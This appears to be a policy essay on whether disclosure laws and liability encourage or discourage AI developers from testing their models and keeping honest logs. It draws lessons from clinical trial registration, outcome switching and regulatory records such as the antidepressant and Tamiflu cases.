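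*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concludes that sellers investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, because some of their spending only gets them a better price and helps no one else, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that compulsory disclosure is no longer ideal if sellers know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers usually do, since they have already seen how the model behaves in training and in lighter tests, and those who suspect a bad result have the most reason to avoid a formal test.

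Polinsky and Shavell's results stay the same under a negligence rule, where a company pays for harm only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, the company pays regardless of care. Buyers then expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so it no longer matters whether disclosure is compulsory or voluntary. The company still has a reason to test, because it will pay for any harm. Strict liability would be an attractive solution for AI, but it depends on the company being able to pay, which is doubtful for the catastrophes that the frontier AI laws cover. It also depends on damages being based only on the harm, and not on what the company knew.

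Tougher enforcement of disclosure rules doesn't clearly help. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) presents a model in which stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search for information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) finds that sellers may disclose less often when damages for withholding rise or detection becomes more likely. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more attractive.

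Developers can also choose tests that can't reveal much that would embarrass them. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) argue in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that sellers who choose what information to produce will tend towards simple pass/fail tests. A model card that gives a result only as "below the threshold" is reporting in this pass/fail form.

However, secrecy can sometimes help the decision maker. Herresthal models an agent who tests a product for a decision maker with a higher safety standard. If their standards are far enough apart, both can be better off when the agent tests in private and chooses what to disclose. If the standards are closer, private testing can help the agent but harm the decision maker.

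### The price of an honest log

These models mainly concern lost sales. In a lawsuit, a record of what a company knew can also increase the damages it pays. Suppose an AI model has a 0.2 chance of a dangerous flaw. The flaw costs the developer $50 million if it goes unnoticed and $10 million to fix if the developer finds it. A test that always finds the flaw costs $3 million.

Without the test, the developer expects to lose 0.2 × 50 = 10. With the test, it expects to lose 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5. So the developer gains 5 by testing, or 0.2 × 40 − 3.

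If the developer writes the flaw down, there is a 0.3 chance that the record surfaces in court and adds 100 in damages. This can happen even if the developer fixes the flaw, for example if it had already hurt someone. The expected damages are 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, which raises the cost of testing to 11, so the developer is now worse off by 1 if it tests. At a 0.25 chance of the record surfacing, the developer would be indifferent, so a fairly small change in legal risk can decide whether it runs the test.

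A penalty for not testing can reverse the result. If the expected penalty is 4 (for example, a fine of 40 with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught), not testing costs 14, and testing is better by 3. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) proposes this kind of remedy for companies that avoid checking their own compliance with environmental law, with fines that depend on how hard a company had investigated.

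But the developer could also sanitise the log, or run the test without keeping one. The table is based on the assumptions that sanitising the log halves the expected damages and that a regulator can recognise a test only by its log. A test without a log therefore draws the same penalty as no test.

| Choice | Cost of testing, fixing and missed flaws | Expected damages from the record | Total without a penalty | Total with an expected penalty of 4 |
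|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Test with a full log | 5 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| Test without a log | 5 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Test with a sanitised log | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The cheapest choice is to test and write nothing down if there is no penalty for failing to test, and to sanitise the log if there is one. An expected penalty above 1 makes keeping a full log cheaper than not testing, and one above 6 makes it cheaper than testing without a log. But no penalty for failing to test can make a full log cheaper than a sanitised one, because both satisfy the regulator. That would take a separate expected penalty of more than 3 for sanitising, or a rule that stops honest records from adding to damages.

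The example probably understates the drawbacks of testing without a log. Engineers need logs to reproduce a flaw and check that the fix worked, and nobody could remember everything that happens in a long agent test. If the extra work and failed fixes from having no log add up to more than 6, keeping the full log is better even with no penalty. Sanitised logs have a similar drawback if they leave out details the engineers later need.

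The 50 also counts only the developer's own losses. If half of that loss fell on people the developer never had to compensate, the developer would gain 0.2 × 15 − 3 = 0 from testing, even if the record posed no risk. Too little liability for harm therefore discourages testing, just as legal exposure can when it penalizes developers for what they know.

Legal scholars have long argued that the law discourages companies from testing toxic chemicals. Wagner (2004) complains that existing laws don't require companies to assess the harm they might cause, and burden them with more regulation if they do. Lin, in *Deciphering the chemical soup*, calls the failure to test chemicals a rational response to markets, liability rules and regulation, and wants to use public nuisance law to compel testing. A duty to test has limits, though, because regulators must decide in advance what the test should be.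 Polinsky and Shavell note that US bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried to encourage disclosure by lowering fines for companies that promptly report and correct violations they find themselves. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that the violations companies disclosed under this audit policy were mostly minor, and that more than 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping. Companies may have kept quiet about serious violations, or they may have had few to disclose, but either way the policy didn't bring many to light.

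### How exposure could improve records

Legal exposure can also give developers a reason to test, because a log can show that a developer tested carefully and had good reason to think its model was safe. The example left this out, since only bad findings had consequences in court. Suppose that when there is no flaw, the clean log has a 0.3 chance of coming up in a lawsuit and saving the developer 10. With a 0.8 chance of no flaw, this adds 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4 to the expected value of testing, enough to turn a loss of 1 into a gain of 1.4 without any penalty. The benefit is small in each case but arises often, since most models in the example have no flaw.

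A developer that relies on the good-faith defence in California's or New York's law would also benefit from such a log. Notes that contain only good news would be less convincing, particularly if an engineer's messages contradict them.

Courts can also treat a missing test as negligence, which raises both the 50 for an unnoticed flaw and the gain from testing. Testers may also be more careful if they expect hostile readers. An engineer who expects an expert witness to go through the scoring code has a reason to check it for bugs first, and those checks would help researchers directly.

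Both effects could occur in the same company. It might run more of the standard tests that a court would expect, and document them well, but lose its most informative notes because it discourages staff from writing down open-ended worries.

### Records written for auditors

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), offers an explanation that doesn't depend on people being afraid or hiding anything. His book *The Audit Society* describes how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching, technology and the environment, and traces this to political demands for accountability and control. Auditors can't observe everything an organisation does, so they check its internal controls and records, and the organisation formalises its work to give them something to check. LSE's summary of his research describes organisations that adopted numerical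 performance measures to make themselves "auditable". Organisations then start writing audited records for auditors, and other readers may learn less from them about the work.

For an AI developer, this could mean a complete set of forms with test names, dates, thresholds and signatures, but no note that the model behaved oddly in run 40 and seemed to recognise the test. Staff would have left the observation out because the form had no place for it and no auditor would notice it was missing, not because they wanted to hide it. The EU's code partly encourages this by letting companies compile evidence of their compliance after the AI Office asks for it.

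Power (2024) recalls in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* that his critics wanted to know by what mechanism these effects persist. Power (2021) answers in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that people who have to leave an audit trail become disposed to keep producing accounts that an auditor can follow. He adds that auditing doesn't have to undermine the work and can improve it. For instance, an audit that requires raw transcripts and counts of crashed runs would serve researchers well. Much depends on whether auditors require roughly what a second research team would need.

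### Predictions to hold against the evidence

These arguments lead to different predictions, but some of the differences are hard to observe. AI developers are likely to test more as their models become more capable, so a rise in testing after a new law wouldn't show that the law caused it. Comparing similar companies, or similar tests, that differ in legal exposure would be more informative.

| Argument | What should happen | What would count against it |
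|---|---|---|
| Silence looks bad (Grossman, Milgrom) | When outsiders know that a test took place, developers publish almost every result, even without a legal duty | Many results of publicly known tests stay unpublished |
| Bad news can pass for no news (Dye) | Published results are too favourable, and less so once the start of each test is public | Registering tests makes no difference to what developers publish |
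| Compulsory disclosure discourages testing (Matthews and Postlewaite, Polinsky and Shavell) | Developers run fewer optional tests after a disclosure law, while required tests continue | Optional testing holds up relative to developers outside the law |
| Damaging records add to legal costs (the invented example) | Bad findings disappear from logs and messages, especially where lawsuits are likely | Records are equally candid where legal risk is high and where it is low |
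| Exposure improves records | Logs contain more failed runs, dated reasons and corrections | Only the wording and the number of documents change |
| Records serve the auditor (Power) | Records become longer and more uniform but less useful for repeating a test, whether the news is good or bad | Outside teams can repeat more tests from audited records than from unaudited ones |

Evidence of selective reporting will be easier to find than evidence of skipped tests, which leave almost no trace. Researchers can compare plans with publications to count missing or altered results, but they can't count tests that a company chose not to plan. If few results go missing after a disclosure rule takes effect, companies may have become more honest, or they may have stopped running the tests most likely to embarrass them.

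## Did public registration stop selective reporting of clinical trials?

Medicine offers the best check on these predictions because it has the most experience of any field with requiring researchers to announce a test before they run it. Registration has not stopped selective reporting of clinical trials, but it has probably reduced it and has made it much easier to catch. The results of almost every study of registration's effects have a plausible rival explanation, though.

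### What researchers enter

The US National Library of Medicine maintains ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest trial registry. The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024 (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*). To register a drug trial, its sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) enters the design, the timeline, the locations, who can take part, and the primary outcome. The primary outcome is the main measure of whether the treatment works, such as deaths within two years. Secondary outcomes are less important measures, such as blood pressure.

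After the trial, the sponsor adds the number of participants at each stage, their characteristics at the start, any harmful events, and the results for every primary and secondary outcome.

Naming the primary outcome in advance matters because researchers measure many things. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing and a team tests ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A team that can choose its primary outcome afterwards can present the significant measure as the purpose of the trial. If the registry entry names deaths within two years as the primary outcome, anyone who compares it with the published paper can see that the team switched.

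However, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) point out in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* that sponsors don't have to describe their statistical analysis in advance, and that few do. Sponsors can also edit a registry entry at any time. The registry keeps the old versions but displays the latest one.

### How a reform became a legal duty

In the 1980s, researchers such as Robert John Simes and Kay Dickersin showed that selective reporting distorted the evidence on treatments. *Clinical Trial Registration*, a short history, describes how HIV and cancer patients also pressed for lists of trials they could join. The registries of the 1990s were mostly voluntary and uncoordinated. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov to list trials of treatments for serious diseases, and the site opened in 2000.

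Then a scandal broke over the antidepressant paroxetine. Its maker had suppressed and misreported evidence that the drug harmed young people, and eventually paid the US government a large settlement. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes many leading journals, announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if it had been registered by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose sharply. The editors had no legal power, but researchers need publications and companies want their drugs to appear in prestigious journals.

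The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 then required sponsors of many US drug and medical device trials to register them and post results. The FDA, which regulates medicines, enforces the act, and a detailed rule has been in force since January 2017. Sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, a looser deadline than the journals set. They must post results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome unless they get an extension, for example while a new drug awaits approval.

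The law does not cover phase 1 trials, the first small safety trials in people, or studies that only observe patients. Califf and colleagues report an FDA estimate that the law covers less than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023.

### Fewer positive results after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. All of the newer trials were registered before publication, while none of the older ones were.

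The paper also suggests that switching primary outcomes could explain the older trials' positive results. Twelve of the 25 newer trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to make those measures their primary outcomes, about half of the newer trials might have looked positive too. But the paper doesn't show that any of the older trials actually switched outcomes.

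Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations. The newer trials were about as likely as the older ones to compare the treatment with a placebo (64% against 60%), so they were not more likely to test it against another treatment. Companies had contributed money or drugs to nearly all of the newer trials, which should have made favorable results more common, not less. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any added treatment to show a benefit, and the funding institute had become more closely involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their data cannot establish a cause.

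The drop doesn't seem to be due to the older trials more often measuring things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which treatments can improve more easily than survival. By a rough count from the paper's list, 7 of the 14 older trials that measured deaths or events such as strokes found a benefit, against 1 of the 21 newer ones.

A bigger problem is that the paper counts a trial as preregistered if its team registered it before publishing the results, even if the trial had already started. By the paper's own dates, 18 of the 25 newer trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so they could not have been registered at the start. Their teams may well have fixed the primary outcome in a private plan, but any benefit would then come from that plan rather than from registration. Since every newer trial was registered and no older one was, the comparison cannot separate the effect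 of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

### Results that barely pass

Decker and Ottaviani avoid the problem of dates by comparing trials from the same period. They checked whether the results of 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov piled up just past the 5% significance threshold. A pile-up suggests that some teams tried different analyses until one passed, or left out results that narrowly failed.

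Among the 1,206 trials registered after they had started, primary results were about 54% more common just past the threshold than just short of it. The 3,604 trials registered on time showed no significant jump. Neither group had a jump in secondary outcomes, which makes sense because a trial's success rarely depends on them.

They then looked only at results in a narrow band around the threshold. In the late group, 63% of these were significant, about 9 percentage points more than in the punctual group. The gap grew to about 12 points, but with less statistical certainty, when they compared trials by the same sponsor and adjusted for safeguards such as blinding. It shrank with wider bands and nearly vanished under the strictest adjustments. Decker and Ottaviani expected some shrinkage because a wider band picks up real differences between drugs.

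Careful teams may be more likely to register on time and to report honestly. Comparing trials by the same sponsor reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one sponsor employs many teams.

Late registration can also be selective, because a sponsor that waits can see how the trial is going and register it only if the results look good. The jump came mainly from trials registered very late, by more than a tenth of the trial's length. Sponsors may have registered some of these because the trials had succeeded, in which case registering on time didn't change how anyone analysed the data.

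The sample also leaves out most eligible trials, because only 43.5% had posted any results and only 9.5% gave an exact figure that Decker and Ottaviani could use. A trial that was registered on time but never posted results cannot add to a pile-up. Their finding is therefore good evidence that investigators who register on time manipulate their reported results less, but it is not evidence about the results they withhold.

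Other research on this is mixed. Decker and Ottaviani cite Fang, Gordon and Humphreys (2015), who found no evidence that the journals' rule had reduced publication bias, and Oostrom (2022), who found that preregistration reduced the bias towards the sponsor's drug in trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* follows whole trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs approved between 2005 and 2014, from the FDA's approval decisions to the journals. Of the 101 earlier trials, which the 2007 Act did not cover, 64% were registered and 10% had posted results. All 41 trials under the Act were registered and had posted results. Among the earlier trials, 29 did not have positive results. Ten of these never appeared in a journal, and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. Only six trials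 under the Act did not have positive results. All six appeared in a journal, one with a misleading interpretation.

Six trials are weak evidence for what looks like a big improvement. Even if the Act had changed nothing, there would have been roughly a one-in-ten chance that all six would be published. The study also covers only drugs that won approval, and a company whose drug has failed has much less reason to keep the FDA happy.

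### Outcome switching in leading journals

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those planned in a protocol (the detailed plan of a trial) from before the trial began, or in the registry entry if they found no such protocol. If the paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, since there are often good reasons for changes.

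Even by this standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 unplanned outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing the additions.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Some editors dismissed registry entries as vague or out of date, and one trial did have three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period. *JAMA*'s editors thought errors in a registry were mainly a matter for the people who run it. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken the team one to seven hours per trial.

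Ten years after the journals made registration compulsory, they were not consistently checking papers against the registry entries. Registration had created evidence of outcome switching, but the journals, which were best placed to act on it, often did not.

It is harder to tell how much harm these discrepancies did, because a discrepancy doesn't prove bias. Some teams may have saved their missing secondary outcomes for a later paper, and an extra outcome can be harmless if readers don't mistake it for a planned one. Missing primary outcomes are more serious, and 13 of the 67 trials had at least one. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 similar studies, in which the typical study found a discrepancy in the primary outcomes of 31% of trials. In the eight studies that checked the effect on results, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials, which suggests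 that switching is partly due to bias and partly to carelessness. These figures don't show whether switching has become rarer, because outsiders could seldom see a trial's plan before registries existed.

### Missing results and missing fines

The duty to post results is the part of the system most like the new AI laws. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first full assessment of compliance with the 2017 rule. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 1,722 had met the one-year deadline and 1,523 had posted nothing by September 2019, according to Health Exec's *More than half of clinical studies fail to post results*. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues thought lack of enforcement was the likely cause.

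The FDA (2026) gives newer figures for trials that the law very probably covers, and TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) quotes a newer estimate from an independent tracker. For comparison, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports on trials that are almost all outside the US law, and Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) gives figures for France.

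| Trials | Counted by | Share without results |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2017 US rule, September 2019 | DeVito and colleagues | 36% |
| Very probably under US law, 2026 | FDA | 29.6% |
| Under US law, 2026 | Independent tracker | 21.5% |
| UK universities' trials in the US registry, October 2020 | *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities* | About 90% |
| French private-sector trials completed in 2021, after three years | Prescrire | 31% |
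| French public-sector trials completed in 2021, after three years | Prescrire | 79% |

Trials whose results must be reported under US law are far more likely to have results in the US registry than the British trials not covered by that law. The law probably explains part of this gap. But British universities have little reason to use an American registry, and some of their results may be in journals or other registries.

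Results also go missing for reasons other than concealment. In both France and the US, companies post results more reliably than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, even though companies have more money at stake in a bad result. Large companies have staff who handle the paperwork, which may explain the difference more than honesty does. TranspariMED, which campaigns for access to trial results, thinks concealment is less of a problem in universities, where researchers gain little from writing up a trial that failed. Califf and colleagues mention sponsors that no longer exist and confusion about the rules.

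Fear of fines can hardly explain why most sponsors comply. The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, so a trial that is a year late could cost $3.65 million. But by April 2026 the agency had sent only 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's own list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, has no entries dated 2025. TranspariMED found that the agency had never imposed a fine.

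Enforcement picked up in 2026. On March 30, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. In October, it sent two more noncompliance letters, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). The European Medicines Agency has also begun to enforce its rules on reporting results, according to *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (GMJ News, 2026).

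TranspariMED, which had suggested the mass messages, expects them to bring out hundreds of missing results, as similar reminders did in Europe. Others are sceptical. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted fines.

The FDA is cautious because it must gather evidence that the law covers a trial before it can act, which can mean reviewing confidential files one trial at a time. Outsiders can't see those files, which may help explain why the tracker's figure and the FDA's are eight points apart. Califf and colleagues, who had all worked at the FDA, defend its step-by-step approach as very effective for the trials that receive notices, which may be true, but very few trials receive them.

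### Signs of form-filling

Michael Power's theory predicts that people will produce records to satisfy whoever checks them. Trial registries show signs of this.

Late registration is the clearest problem. In Decker and Ottaviani's data, the share of drug trials registered on time rose over the years and levelled off at about 80%. A late entry still puts the trial on the public list, which helps patients and reviewers, but it does little to commit researchers to a plan in advance. Economists have a similar registry that they are not legally required to use, and only half of the experiments in it were registered before they began, according to Abrams, Libgober and List (2020), in *Research Registries*.

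Many entries are also too vague to commit researchers to a specific outcome measure. Abrams and colleagues read 300 economics entries and found none with a primary outcome that specified both how the researchers would construct the measure and when they would take it. For example, researchers might register a plan to count the fruit that each person eats, without saying which fruit or in which month. Entries in a comparable sample from the first five years of ClinicalTrials.gov were only somewhat more specific. Medical entries may have improved since then, but vague entries make outcome switching look less common than it is, because readers cannot show that a paper departed from an entry that fits almost any result.

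Edits are harder to judge because sponsors often have honest reasons to update an entry, such as adding detail as the trial proceeds. But the displayed version may contain outcomes the sponsor chose after the trial began, and a reader who doesn't open the entry's history will take them for the original plan. Goldacre and colleagues had to search old versions for the last one from before the trial began.

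Posted results often lack basic statistical analysis. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only half of the completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect, or a test of its significance, for the first primary outcome. A sponsor can post the raw numbers for each group and leave readers to work out whether the treatment had an effect. However, nearly half of the trials in that study seemed to be under no legal duty to post results, so some of the entries without an analysis were posted voluntarily.

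Sponsors also tend to post results when they have to. In the study of psychiatric and neurological drugs, sponsors posted results for 78% of the trials under the 2007 Act within 30 days of the drug's approval, when delayed results fall due. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. Some of those delays were probably legal, given the extensions. Posting at the last moment doesn't necessarily indicate poor quality, but it suggests that sponsors post because of the deadline.

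*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared what sponsors posted on the registry with what they published for late-stage trials in leading journals, and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. Both typing errors and changed primary results count as discrepancies, so the figure is stronger evidence of carelessness than of deception.

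### Did sponsors run fewer trials?

Some economists predict that compulsory disclosure will discourage testing. The number of drug trials shows little sign of this. Decker and Ottaviani counted 3,000 to 4,000 new trials a year in the registry from 2007 to 2019, and almost 5,000 in 2020 and 2021. But drug companies cannot sell a new drug in the US without trials, so these counts are a poor test of the theory. Disclosure is most likely to discourage optional trials, such as a study of the side effects of a drug that is already selling well.

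More worryingly, Kaplan's newer study found that the number of studies behind each new drug has fallen steadily since 2016, and that from 2017 the most common number was one. The 2017 reporting rule took effect at about the same time and may have contributed. But the FDA was also becoming more flexible about how much evidence it wanted, which would lead companies to run fewer trials whatever the disclosure rules. Kaplan's figures can't separate the two causes.

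### What carries over to AI tests

AI evaluations also need precisely defined outcomes. A developer could have registered the invented cyberattack test with "success rate on 100 tasks" as its primary outcome, and that description fits the 18%, the 19% and the 34%. A useful entry would state whether the developer counts runs or tasks, how many attempts the model gets, what happens to crashed runs, which elicitation methods are used, and which model version is tested. Most of these are settings in the test software, so writing them down in advance would take minutes.

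The FDA has struggled with enforcement because it can't easily tell which trials the law covers. An AI law that applied only to tests "relevant" to some risk would be hard to enforce for the same reason. A rule covering every test a developer cites in a model card would be easier to check but would miss uncited tests.

An AI developer can repeat a 500-run test over a weekend, while a drug company that dislikes a result can't quietly rerun a 500-patient trial. Suppose a model's true success rate is 22% and the danger threshold is 20%. If the runs are independent, the model has about a 13% chance of scoring below the threshold on one 500-run test. If the developer repeats the test until it has five scores, the chance that at least one is below the threshold rises to about 50%. Registration would prevent selective reporting of these scores only if the developer had to enter every repetition,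 including those it called debugging.

Outsiders also benefit when tests are easy to repeat. The economists Lucas Coffman and Muriel Niederle (2015), cited by Decker and Ottaviani, argue that plans written in advance add little where other teams can repeat the experiment. If independent testers had access to the model and the test code, they could check a suspicious score in days. Registration therefore matters most for AI tests that outsiders can't repeat, such as those on unreleased models or with secret tasks.

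AI tests also lack a fixed starting point. Abrams and colleagues suggest that one reason registries focus on randomised trials is that each has an explicit start and end. A trial starts when the first patient enrols, and hospitals and ethics committees can usually confirm the date. An AI developer tests throughout training, tries out prompts, fixes bugs and tests again, often without an outside witness. It could see the result first, register a plan that fits, and then run the test it reports. A registry for AI would need a different event that outsiders can verify, such as the release of the model, and even then the developer could have tested privately for months before registering a plan.

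Abrams and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that banning late registration can increase the total number of registrations. If researchers can register late, they have a reason to wait until they see the result before deciding whether registering is worthwhile, and a ban removes that option. The ban would be hard to apply to AI evaluations unless they had a clear start date.

The number of tests is another problem. If checking an AI test against its plan took as long as Goldacre and colleagues needed for a trial, 1,000 tests would take 1,000 to 7,000 hours, or up to about four years of one person's work. Software could do much of this if both the plan and the log were in a standard format, which medical protocols and papers never were. But thousands of routine entries in a registry could make the few that matter hard to find, and developers would be tempted to fill in entries automatically.

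The statistical method that Decker and Ottaviani used would probably not work for AI safety evaluations. They started with 10,120 results, and only 1,033 were close enough to the threshold for their main comparison. A handful of AI developers with different tests and danger thresholds won't produce enough results to reveal a cluster just below those thresholds.

AI developers also don't face the pressure that made registration normal in medicine. Researchers registered their trials because journals would otherwise have rejected their papers, but AI developers publish their own model cards. California's and New York's laws don't require a licence to release a model, so no regulator is in the FDA's position of seeing test results before a product goes on sale. The EU's AI Office comes closest, since it receives a report by the time of release, but it doesn't approve models.

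However, an AI log can reveal more than a trial registry. ClinicalTrials.gov holds summaries, so a reader who suspects outcome switching usually can't calculate the result that the sponsor left out. Even if the developer had never registered a plan, anyone with the full log of the cyberattack test could calculate all three scores in minutes, though they wouldn't know how many other logs the developer had deleted.

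## Do files kept for regulators tell more than papers written for journals?

Drug regulators hold records that are much closer to a full log than the summaries on ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers who obtained these records have repeatedly found that the published papers were misleading, so a legal duty can produce a better scientific record than journals do. But toxicologists have argued for years about whether regulators put too much trust in well-documented studies with weak designs.

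### Two records of the same antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's internal reviews of 12 antidepressants with published journal articles. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The team got the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had obtained paper copies under the Freedom of Information Act, and the rest from the FDA's website.

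The team searched medical databases and the reference lists of review articles for a paper on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline. They matched papers to trials by the drug, the doses, the number of patients, any comparison drug, the length of the trial and the lead investigator. Few papers named a primary outcome, so the team took the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results as the paper's main finding. They then checked whether that finding agreed with the FDA's verdict on the outcome the company had planned.

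| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published papers reported positive results for 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. The papers presented 11 trials as positive that the FDA had judged questionable or negative. Nine of those papers left out the planned primary result, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

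The drugs also looked more effective in the papers than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the difference between drug and placebo by the spread of patients' scores. The average was 0.41 in the papers and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat placebo, but by about a quarter less than in the papers. The study can't show who was responsible, since companies may not have submitted the bad results or journals may have rejected them.

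The FDA's files avoided this bias because the agency receives a company's plans before its results. A company must register each trial it intends to use in an application and specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. A company that dropped a trial or switched its outcome would therefore contradict a document the agency already had.

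Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 30 trials, 15 were positive, and journals published all of them as positive. Journals reported seven of the other 15 (47%) as failures, compared with about one in ten failed trials of the older drugs (3 of 36 in the original paper, 4 of 37 by the follow-up's count). The exaggeration of efficacy fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the team included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

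Six of the newer trials were never published in a journal. Two more, both failures, appeared only in a combined paper, which reported a success because it handled patients who dropped out differently. All 22 trials with a registry number in the team's list were published in some form, so none of the six unpublished trials has one. Registration may have made trials harder to withhold, or companies may have registered mainly the trials they expected to publish.

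Turner and colleagues think the rules on registration and reporting probably played a major role in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought it about anyway. Four new drugs are too few to separate these causes. But the papers became more candid as legal pressure grew, which is the opposite of what we would expect if such pressure simply made companies disclose less.

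### The reports behind the Tamiflu papers

Companies write a standardised clinical study report for each trial and send it to regulators. These reports can run to thousands of pages, and companies and regulators long treated them as confidential. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes them as the most complete record of how a trial was planned and run and what it found.

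Study reports contain far more than journal papers and registry entries do. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* found that study reports gave complete information for 86% of the outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths and side effects, while journal papers and registry entries together did so for 39%. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes another comparison, in which the German drug-assessment institute IQWiG looked for 12 basic items about a trial's methods and results. Study reports covered 90% of them completely, registry entries 51% and papers 46%. So even a well-run registry leaves out much of what companies have already written down.

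The best-known case where this mattered is the flu drug Tamiflu, which European governments stockpiled during the 2009 flu pandemic. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, the belief that it worked depended on trials published only as a pooled analysis sponsored by the manufacturer, Roche. Doshi and his colleagues at Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for the study reports but at first failed to get them.

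The group later obtained many of the reports. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) was based on these and on regulators' comments rather than on journal papers. The group found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by less than a day, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Its effect on serious complications such as pneumonia was unclear, though reducing them had been a major reason for the stockpiles. The European regulator's product information had stated that the drug reduced complications significantly, so a regulator's approval did not remove the need for outsiders to read the reports.

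The argument continued after the new assessment. A later analysis funded by Roche also found a benefit of about a day in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu, but none in people who only had similar symptoms. Supporters of the drug could say that the Cochrane group had understated the benefit by counting people without flu. But doctors who prescribe before a test result arrives might care more about the figure that includes those people. In 2016 European countries still generally recommended drugs of this type for patients in hospital with severe flu, as Penttinen and Catchpole (2016) reported in *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*.

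The *British Medical Journal* put Roche's study reports in an open database, which let other teams check the evidence from then on. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* later used them to address a question that the original papers had left open.

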